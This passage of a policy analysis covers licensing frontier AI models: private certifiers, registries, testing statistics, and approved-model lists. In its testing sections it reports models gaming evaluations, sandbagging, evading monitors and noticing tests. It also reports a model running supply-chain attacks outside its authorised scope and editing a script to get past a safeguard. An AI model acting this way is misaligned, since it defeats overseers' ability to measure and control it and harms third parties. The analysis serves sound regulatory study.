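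One weakness in the reply is that Rasser relies partly on fixed, staggered terms to protect his agency's leaders, while Thomas writes that since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Published criteria, written reasons and appeals to the courts would still restrain a president. But a new agency would leave the old export powers in place unless Congress limited them in the same statute.

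In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take control of frontier AI whatever critics say, because he thinks no government will leave such powerful technology in private hands. He would therefore divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside organisations.

### What happens while a model waits

The *Economist* leader argues that societies adapt to AI best when it improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power over everyone else. When the models were released, the public would have to cope with several generations of change at once. If a new generation arrived every four months, a one-month review would keep the public one month behind, but a year-long refusal would mean releasing three generations together.

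Holding models back also works only while competitors are behind. According to the leader, China's best models are mostly open-weight and trail America's by months, and restrictions on chips and copying will probably gain a year at most.

Ball adds that developers need real users to improve their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable with very tight restrictions, and he thinks the company could have learned from experience which ones it could safely relax, but it couldn't do so while the model was switched off.

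A short delay does have advantages. Through Project Glasswing, companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's effort to repair flaws that Mythos had found in important software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws. The leader calls an evaluation period followed by a staggered release a good start. Its objection is therefore strong against long or open-ended refusals but barely applies to a 30-day review.

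A licence to train avoids one part of the problem, because if a regulator refuses the licence, nobody gets privileged access to the model. But the public also loses whatever good the model would have done.

### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

Under Ball's alternative, a legislature would set up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission would check private organisations' technical ability and independence from the industry, and license those that passed to certify developers. Several of these organisations would compete, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could apply to one of them or stay out of the scheme.

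If Larkfield applied and passed, its certifier would audit it every year. In return, Larkfield would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people did with its model. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue Larkfield for damages unless Larkfield had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. But the hospital could still sue if Larkfield's own agents escaped during a test and attacked it, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

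Ball offers this protection because he thinks judges and juries are badly placed to write safety standards for AI. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks AI will become an equally basic service. He also argues that victims sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he expects anyone it harmed would have sued Anthropic, however little it was to blame. By his figures, about half of the compensation awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under a special scheme for vaccine injuries.

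Ball's own scheme, though, would give the hospital nothing from Larkfield if Larkfield had been merely careless. He is open to limiting full protection to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

Protection from lawsuits will attract developers only if they fear being sued. If Trager and colleagues are right that American law makes such suits hard to bring, Ball's proposal would protect developers from a fairly small risk. Ball also expects the certificate to help them win business customers, which may be the better incentive.

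A certifier could refuse Larkfield a certificate or take one away, but Larkfield could still release its model. The commission could also revoke a certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since one client's disaster could lead to all the others losing their protection. He admits that the measure is crude. Revocation would be hardest to use against a certifier that covered most of the industry, because it would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once.

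### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the test scores that make a model "frontier-class" and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own so that developers could not prepare their models for them. It could also coordinate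 a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This second stage would be a licence to release, with a private body examining the models, so Hassabis is proposing a different kind of licensing authority more than an alternative to licensing.

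The plan quickly won support from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to TechCentral. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. The administration has since relied on its voluntary accord, under which no outside body can refuse a model or expel a developer. Baker Botts describes the accord as having no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA reports that at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would introduce controls to stop models from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly.

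Much depends on who controls the board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would bar industry from funding the writing of safety standards. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests.

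Thomas would keep industry on the board but give independent members a majority of two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would fund the body through a levy on providers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw the money. He thinks a private board is the best protection against political interference, because the president could not dismiss its members. However, the companies it regulates would have more influence over it than over a government agency.

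Hassabis does not explain who would punish a developer or hear its appeal. In finance, FINRA can discipline and expel its members, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, while the SEC keeps authority over consequential decisions. Thomas's version would make membership compulsory for frontier developers. The body's staff could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the government supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

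Most of this would require a statute, but he suggests that the president could start without one by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards.

### Registration without approval

A government could also require developers only to report what they have built. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries with no licensing requirement or compulsory safety standards. A developer would report a qualifying model before public deployment, with basic information such as the computation used in training and the results of its own tests, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year.

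McKernon and colleagues would place the main penalty on companies that use unregistered models, not on individual chatbot users. Businesses could use only registered models, much as American pharmacies may fill prescriptions for controlled drugs only from licensed practitioners. A phone maker that built an unregistered model into its products could face a fine, so it would demand proof of registration from the developer. McKernon and colleagues prefer this to relying on direct enforcement because a registry office is unlikely to have enough inspectors. The government could also fine the developer of an unregistered model a share of its yearly turnover.

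Unlike Ball's scheme, the registry proposal would have the government run the system itself so that officials learn about the technology. It cites the failures of credit-rating agencies and of Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as reasons to limit outsourcing. But Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the registry proposal, also worked with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on the paper about competing private regulators that inspired much of Ball's scheme.

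The registry office could not refuse a model for being dangerous. If Larkfield truthfully reported that its model was very good at breaking into power stations, it would have met the requirement. The office could reject an incomplete entry, and since customers could not use the model until it was registered, a hostile official might delay it by repeatedly asking for more documents. Requiring the office to accept any entry after a fixed number of days would prevent this. Registration would therefore avoid most of the objections to licensing, but only because it lets the developer decide whether to release the model.

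### Insurance among competitors

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, owned by the companies it insures. The oldest mutual insurer in America, the Philadelphia Contributionship, dates from 1752. The proposed insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their spending on safety research. The paper argues that lawsuits alone won't do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

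The insurer would have influence because members would share one another's losses. If five developers owned it equally and one of them caused $1 billion in insured damage, each would bear $200 million. They would therefore all want to know whether the others were careless, and they have the expertise to judge.

An insurer would be better suited to repeated, moderate losses than to the catastrophes that licensing is mainly meant to prevent. Fire insurance works because houses in different streets rarely burn down on the same night. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and they use similar methods, so the same flaw might affect all their models. A large enough disaster could also use up the insurer's whole fund.

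A mutual insurer can normally turn down an applicant, charge it more or end its cover. A developer without cover could still release its model, unless the law made insurance compulsory. If it did, and no other insurer would take the risk, a newcomer's competitors could keep it out of the market. The plan also fits badly with Ball's, whose protection from lawsuits over misuse would remove many of the claims that developers would be insuring against.

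### Whether an international body could rely on them

An international certifier such as the IAIO would need to know whether a country's rules covered every frontier developer there, and whether anyone could act when a model failed. Ball's scheme would not satisfy it, because developers could choose not to join. Private certifiers might still be useful, since Ball expects them to work across borders more easily than governments do. A certifier licensed in both Estmark and Velden could examine Larkfield once for both countries. But Ball currently sees no path to a global authority, and would rather develop American practices that other countries could adopt later.

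National registries could give the IAIO a list of each country's registered frontier models, and McKernon and colleagues want the registries to share this information under common international standards. In an emergency, governments could quickly find out who was responsible for a model. The IAIO would still need some other authority in each country to deal with a dangerous model. It would learn even less from proof of insurance, because an insurer may accept a dangerous developer if the premium is high enough.

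Hassabis's body would be more useful once its tests became compulsory, because it would then cover every frontier model released in the United States, but other countries might not trust it. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to resist an American body funded by American companies, and propose reserving seats on it for those governments. TechCentral adds that nothing in Hassabis's plan gives South Africa, or any other African country, a say in which models reach it. It also quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who argues that international standards for banks worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

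In the long run, Thomas prefers mutual recognition, an idea he takes from Google's policy paper. Mutual recognition would require every participating country to have a body that could refuse a model. Of the four substitutes, only Hassabis's is meant to acquire that power, which would make it a licensing authority.

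## Can examiners establish that a model is safe enough to license?

A public or private body that can refuse a model needs evidence for its decision. Estmark's regulator can't decide on Larkfield's licence from June's test results alone. It also has to know which harm it is trying to prevent, how much risk of that harm Estmark will tolerate, whether the tests measure that risk, and whether the model its staff tested is the one Larkfield will release.

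Examiners should assess how much harm a model enables beyond what people can already do without it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, discuss a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and got pointers on how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model only repeats what is in a library, refusing it a licence prevents very little, and a government might do better to control the materials for making a weapon. They were writing about much weaker models than today's, but examiners still need to compare what people can do with and without the model, which is why Larkfield's trial would include amateurs with only a search engine.

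Testing cannot determine how much risk Estmark should accept. Anthropic's draft bill gives figures for the harm, but a judge would still have to decide how likely that harm must be. Ruling out a one-in-ten chance of that harm takes far less evidence than ruling out a one-in-a-million chance.

To check that the released model is the one they tested, examiners need to compare more than the weights. Customers run the weights with filters, software tools and a limit on computing time, all of which affect what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found that raising the usual limit on an AI agent's computing time changed the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. An examiner who tests with a low limit may therefore miss an ability that a customer with a higher limit will find.

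### The comparison with medicines

In a controlled drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or older treatment. If enough patients take part, a clear difference in health between the groups is probably due to the drug. The patients resemble the people who will later take it, and every pill is the same. Approval also covers a stated use. Guha and colleagues describe how a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must submit a draft label with its trial results.

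A general-purpose model has no stated use. Guha and colleagues point out that car crash tests work because they imitate common accidents on real roads. A developer doesn't know most of what customers will do with a new model, so a regulator can't tell which accidents to test for. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, adds that a user can turn a model from helpful work to harmful work "with a conversation, not a redesign", and concludes that nobody can test such a model exhaustively. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested, and its users may spend weeks trying to make it harm other people.

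AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, accepts that certification could reduce some risks but argues that it would give "at most a false sense of security", since developers themselves can't predict or eliminate their models' errors, such as hallucination, where a model makes up facts. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe in general. It is weaker against a licence that covers a few named dangers, as Amodei proposes. Examiners can at least build a test for breaking into a company's network, and that test can reveal that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack even if they can't predict every fact it will make up.

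Delay is a bigger problem for narrow tests. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of Guha and colleagues' work, establishing a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years. By then, the models may have advanced beyond what the tests cover.

### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

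Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model's true success rate is at least 78%, because with a lower rate it would have had less than about a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). At the median time of 15.4 hours per run, twelve consecutive runs would take about eight days.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off an important Windows protection. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones. The test shows a dangerous ability that AISI's experts had not expected to see that year, but under these conditions it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended real company.

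If the model had failed, the examiners would have learned much less. It might have lacked the ability, been given too little time or the wrong tools, or held back on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in experiments where researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

METR (2026) met a different difficulty when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

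| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two days of work to more than five years of full-time work. METR had been able to give a range of 75 to 350 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

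METR considered none of the three estimates for Sol robust. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, but it relied on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing law could give examiners better access and the right to publish, but it couldn't settle how to score a model that cheats. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cyber abilities tried to cheat at least some of the time.

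### How many clean tests would be enough

Suppose Larkfield's model passes all *n* of its tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The regulator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that makes this chance less than 5%. When *n* is large, the cutoff is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million requests |
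|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

Drug trials have the same statistical limit. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, its true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 victims among a million users. Regulators can accept this risk because the trial also measures the drug's benefits, and because doctors may notice and report a rare side effect after the first few cases. With an AI model, there may be no such warning before it helps a criminal shut down a power grid.

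The practicality of running three million trials depends on the test. If a short question and answer costs one cent, three million cost $30,000. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so three million runs at that price would cost about $504 million. They would take more than 5,000 years if run one after another, or about six months with 10,000 running at once. The long, complicated tasks in which an AI agent could do the most damage are also the slowest and most expensive to repeat.

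Real models don't have clean records. OpenAI tested Astra on simulations of 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is too large to be chance, which is good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on these tasks. In one case, Astra changed a script to get past a safeguard. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags, so a regulator with a limit of one per million tasks would still have to refuse to license it.

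### Where the calculation breaks down

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose Larkfield's three million trials are all variations on 100 basic requests. If the model fails on whole types of request rather than at random, the examiners have in effect run only about 100 independent trials, and the failure rate could still be 3%.

Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of simulated attempts to mislead it with instructions planted in outside material, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would previously have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through, and would now need about 330. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards around the model, but an attacker with a computer can make 330 attempts quickly, then reuse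 and share any that work. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated way of finding attacks that defeat even the best-defended systems. Once attackers have such a method, a regulator can learn little about the danger from the average failure rate.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run, which OpenAI described in 2025 with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model is probably more likely to notice elaborate, artificial situations, which examiners need to test for rare disasters, so running more tests may not make up for the ones it recognises. A model can also find clues in the test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out AISI's name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its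 research, despite initial countermeasures.

AISI ran into several of these problems at once when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. It gave the model a simulated security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with code that other people's programs depend on) against software outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

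Those percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could still be about 6%, roughly the same as Sol's. More runs would show whether those two models differ, but they wouldn't resolve AISI's main reservation, that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It might have attacked because it judged that no real person would suffer, or held back because it suspected that someone was watching. Its rate outside a simulation could therefore be lower or higher than 29.2%.

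In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol, but AISI found it more likely to attack outside that scope. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks. But a regulator that had seen only one set could have reached the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

### What a licence can rest on besides test scores

A regulator can ask for a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Larkfield might argue that criminals won't be able to use its model to shut down a hospital. It would have to show that the model refuses to help with such attacks, that monitors catch most of the harmful requests it doesn't refuse, that thieves can't get the weights, and that staff can cut off a customer within minutes. The examiners could challenge each step separately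 and ask for better evidence where the argument was weak.

The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks the ability to do harm. AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks in November 2024. OpenAI can hardly use it for GPT-6.2 Astra after Zero Energy. Even GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, and OpenAI decided that the model's safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The safety case for such a model depends on how well its safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them.

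Several safeguards can be much stronger than one. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 99% of those it doesn't refuse, only one in 10,000 gets through. This holds only if the two fail independently. If the requests that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor, the figure stays close to one in 100. Astra gives some reason to worry about such shared failures. OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage.

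Inspectors can visit a developer and confirm that its safeguards are in place, though a visit can't confirm that the model has no dangerous tendencies. OpenAI, for example, says that it encrypts saved copies of Astra, limited the model's internal use at first, and has staff on call who can stop a task when a monitor raises an alarm. A developer's practices also give some indirect evidence about the model. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggests that the company would notice something worse.

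But METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. Telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says the usual testing before release doesn't provide. A licensing authority would therefore need the power to investigate how a developer trains and monitors its models, as well as to test the finished product.

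The regulator can also start collecting evidence during training. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating the abilities of partly trained versions to see how predictable progress is. If Larkfield's forecasts are repeatedly wrong, Estmark has good reason to doubt Larkfield's predictions about how the finished model will behave.

After training, a staged release could supply a lot of evidence from real use. If 100 trusted organisations each gave the model 1,000 tasks a day, that would be three million tasks in a month. Nobody would have to invent a test, and the model would have less reason to suspect one because the tasks would be real. However, trusted organisations don't behave like criminals, so a month without observed failures would be weak evidence that the model could withstand determined attackers. The monitors would also have to be good enough to notice failures when they happened.

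All this could justify a licence for limited use under close supervision, but it wouldn't give Estmark a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that no earlier model has caused. AISI reached a similar conclusion after testing Astra. It used records of past incidents to help design the tests, but said that how to spot new kinds of failure was an urgent and open question.

Examiners will often be unable to prove either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States before anyone had found that it caused birth defects. *Certified Safe* would let an examiner refuse a model without proof that it is dangerous. Rasser's rules would put the burden of proof on the government, so a regulator in Kelsey's position could not have kept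 a restriction in place.

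## How an approved-model list would work

If Estmark's regulator approves Larkfield's model for limited use, a cloud provider in Velden needs to be able to look up the approval and its limits. An approved-model list would hold that information. It could use many of the fields in the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose. The rows marked "No" below, and the binding limits in the rows marked "Partly", are additions for the Larkfield example.

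| Field | Entry for Larkfield's model | In the registry of McKernon and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, company number and emergency contact | Yes |
| Licensing authority | Estmark's regulator, with the licence number | No, though a developer could list the licences it holds |
| Version | Family name, unique version name and release date | Yes |
| Fingerprint of the weights | A 64-character code | No |
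| Safeguards | Filters against requests to exploit software flaws, and monitoring for misuse | Partly: security measures and monitoring |
| Permitted uses | General use, including finding software flaws but not exploiting them | Partly: intended uses, which would not bind anyone |
| Permitted users | Customers whose identity Larkfield has checked | No |
| Permitted hosts | Servers under Larkfield's control at Northmere and at one named site in Velden | Partly: the name of any cloud provider |
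| Expiry | Two years after approval | No |
| Current status | Approved, suspended, revoked or expired | Partly: on the market or recalled |

The registry would also record technical details such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. The computation figure could be off by up to 10%, which is accurate enough for a government tracking the industry. But two quite different models could have the same figures, so a host couldn't use them to check which model it was running.

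### Identifying the exact file

A host could check a model file against the list with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single digit produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code.

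Estmark's examiners would calculate the hash of the weights they tested in June. Northmere would calculate the hash of its own copy when loading it onto its machines, and if the two matched, it would know it had the file the examiners tested. This matters because developers save many versions of a model during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that outside evaluators test different versions, which may or may not have been trained against harmful behaviour.

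If the hashes don't match, Northmere learns much less, because Larkfield could change the hash without changing how the model behaves. For example, it could swap two of the model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations, and move their connections with them. Ten neurons in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 (10!) orders, each of which could give an equivalent model a different hash. Saving the same weights in another file format would also change the hash.

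Hashes are therefore useful for a list of permitted models but nearly useless for a list of forbidden ones. If a criminal alters one weight in a forbidden model, the copy's hash no longer matches the one on the list, so Northmere may run it. Northmere must refuse that copy if it may run only files whose hashes are on a list of permitted models.

A list of permitted models would delay even harmless changes, because the developer has to wait for a new entry. If only models above a threshold need an entry, a host that finds no entry for a model can't tell whether it is small and exempt or large and illegal. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large customers that a model is either registered or exempt. But a developer hiding a frontier model would give the same guarantee, so the regulator would need evidence, such as data centre records of the training run.

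A list of forbidden models places no requirements on developers of other models, but officials must find each dangerous model before they can add it. An approved list can serve part of the same purpose if it keeps revoked models listed and marks them as revoked, so that a host can tell a withdrawn model from an unknown one.

### One set of weights, two products

A host needs to know more than whether a model's weights match those of an approved model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its system card describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At launch, only certain American organisations could use Mythos, according to eWeek's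 *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Mythos and Fable would have the same hash. If an entry recorded only the weights, a regulator would have to either let everyone use Mythos or stop the public from using Fable. If the entry also recorded the safeguards and who may use each product, the regulator could approve both on different terms.

The safeguards also affect ordinary work. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands to a computer, even though those tasks did not involve cybersecurity. Examiners therefore need to record which configuration each test used, as Anthropic does in its system card.

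One product may also contain several models. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put this at under 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, according to paddo, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A list entry that covered only Fable's own weights would omit the model on which those attacks succeeded.

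According to paddo, the weights of Fable 5 were also the same before and after the American export ban, so a list of hashes would not have distinguished the product that the Department of Commerce banned from the one it allowed back with new safeguards.

### When a changed model needs a new approval

Larkfield's further training in October changes the hash, so hosts can't run the new version under the old entry. But if every such change needed a full examination, the regulator would soon have far too much to do. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was already a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that the family had grown to at least fifty by 2024.

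An approved-model list would let a developer register similar models as one family, much as the FDA lets a company register different strengths of the same medicine together. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by 20% in size, training computation, amount of data or a tested dangerous ability. A version released more than two years after the first registration would have to be registered under a new family.

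For Larkfield, 20% of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP, which equals ControlAI's threshold for licensing an entire model. Read literally, the rule would also let a developer double the computation through four increases of 19% each (1.19^4 ≈ 2) without triggering a full submission. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it examined.

Whatever the starting point, a rule based on computation is too loose for an approved list, because very little training can make a safe model dangerous. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite BadLlama, a project in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. A better rule would depend on what the change could do:

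| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, known as fine-tuning | Yes | A short retest, then a new approval if dangerous abilities have grown or safeguards have weakened |
| Compression of the same model | Yes | A short retest |
| Training a smaller model to imitate it | Yes, it is a new file | A new approval |
| New tools, or more computing time for each task | No | A new approval if the model can now do things the examiners did not test |
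| Stronger safeguards | No | Immediate use, with notice to the regulator |
| Weaker safeguards or a wider group of users | No | A new approval |

Compression often means storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so the model can run on cheaper machines. Its answers may change slightly, and examiners should check that it still refuses the requests it refused before. Giving a model tools can matter more than compressing it, even though this doesn't change the weights. A model that could only advise on breaking into a network might break in itself once it can run commands.

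Changes to safeguards can be hard to classify. Anthropic adjusted the filters on Fable 5.1 so that they blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Only a test can show whether they still catch the dangerous requests, which would make the change an improvement rather than a weakening. But a developer that discovers a way around its safeguards should be able to fix it that day, because waiting for approval would leave a known flaw in use.

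Aviation regulators already sort changes in this way. An FAA type certificate approves an aircraft design, and a public data sheet lists its engines, weight limits and other conditions. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. A change with no appreciable effect on airworthiness counts as minor. For a major change, the manufacturer can amend its type certificate, and another company can apply for a supplemental type certificate. Very extensive changes require a new type certificate. An AI regulator could issue supplemental entries to companies that retrain another developer's model, which would make clear who was responsible for the result.

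However, amendments can accumulate for decades. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

### China's published lists

China already publishes lists of AI products. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications and functions that use a filed model directly. National filings had stood at 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the regulator added about 50 services a month in 2026.

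The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures behind the system, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts research and other work that the public can't use, so it would not cover a frontier model that a developer kept for itself. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through assessment and filing, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). Providers must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content.

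A legal commentary, Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, explains that a developer usually has to describe the model's origin, its training data and abilities, and how the developer controls content and other risks. Registering an application is simpler because the model behind it has already gone through this process. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a brief report of a Beijing government press conference, suggests that officials don't approve filings automatically. But much of the review concerns content, so a filing is weak evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

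The Chinese lists cover services, and ABC Color notes that the totals don't equal the number of models or companies. In July, the regulator added seven services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Samsung and Huawei. 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* mentions earlier reports that Qwen, a Chinese model, would supply the online part of Apple's service. A product's name may not show whose model it uses.

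China has also had to decide when a changed model needs a new filing. According to a commentary on Mondaq, writing new instructions for a model or connecting it to a company's documents normally doesn't require one, but substantial retraining may. The rules don't give a figure for how much retraining counts, so the commentary suggests considering whether the model's weights or abilities changed and who controls the result. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded one changed filing in September and October. Developers of more than a thousand services must have updated their models more often than that, so the list probably doesn't track individual versions.

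### Who would have to check

McKernon and colleagues would give each registered model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. Businesses might have 6 to 12 months to learn the rules before they had to start checking.

Cloud providers could check most thoroughly because the weights are on their machines. But a customer that rents a whole machine and encrypts its files can hide the weights, so the provider would have to require proof of the hash in the contract. App stores never see the weights if an app sends its users' requests to a remote server. Chinese apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, and a store could compare these with the list, but it couldn't tell whether the app was using that model.

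Customs officers could ask for the list number of a model built into a phone or a robot, but models accessed over the internet never pass through customs. Public agencies that buy models are in a stronger position because they can specify the approved version and its safeguards in the contract, require notice of any change, and stop paying if the approval lapses.

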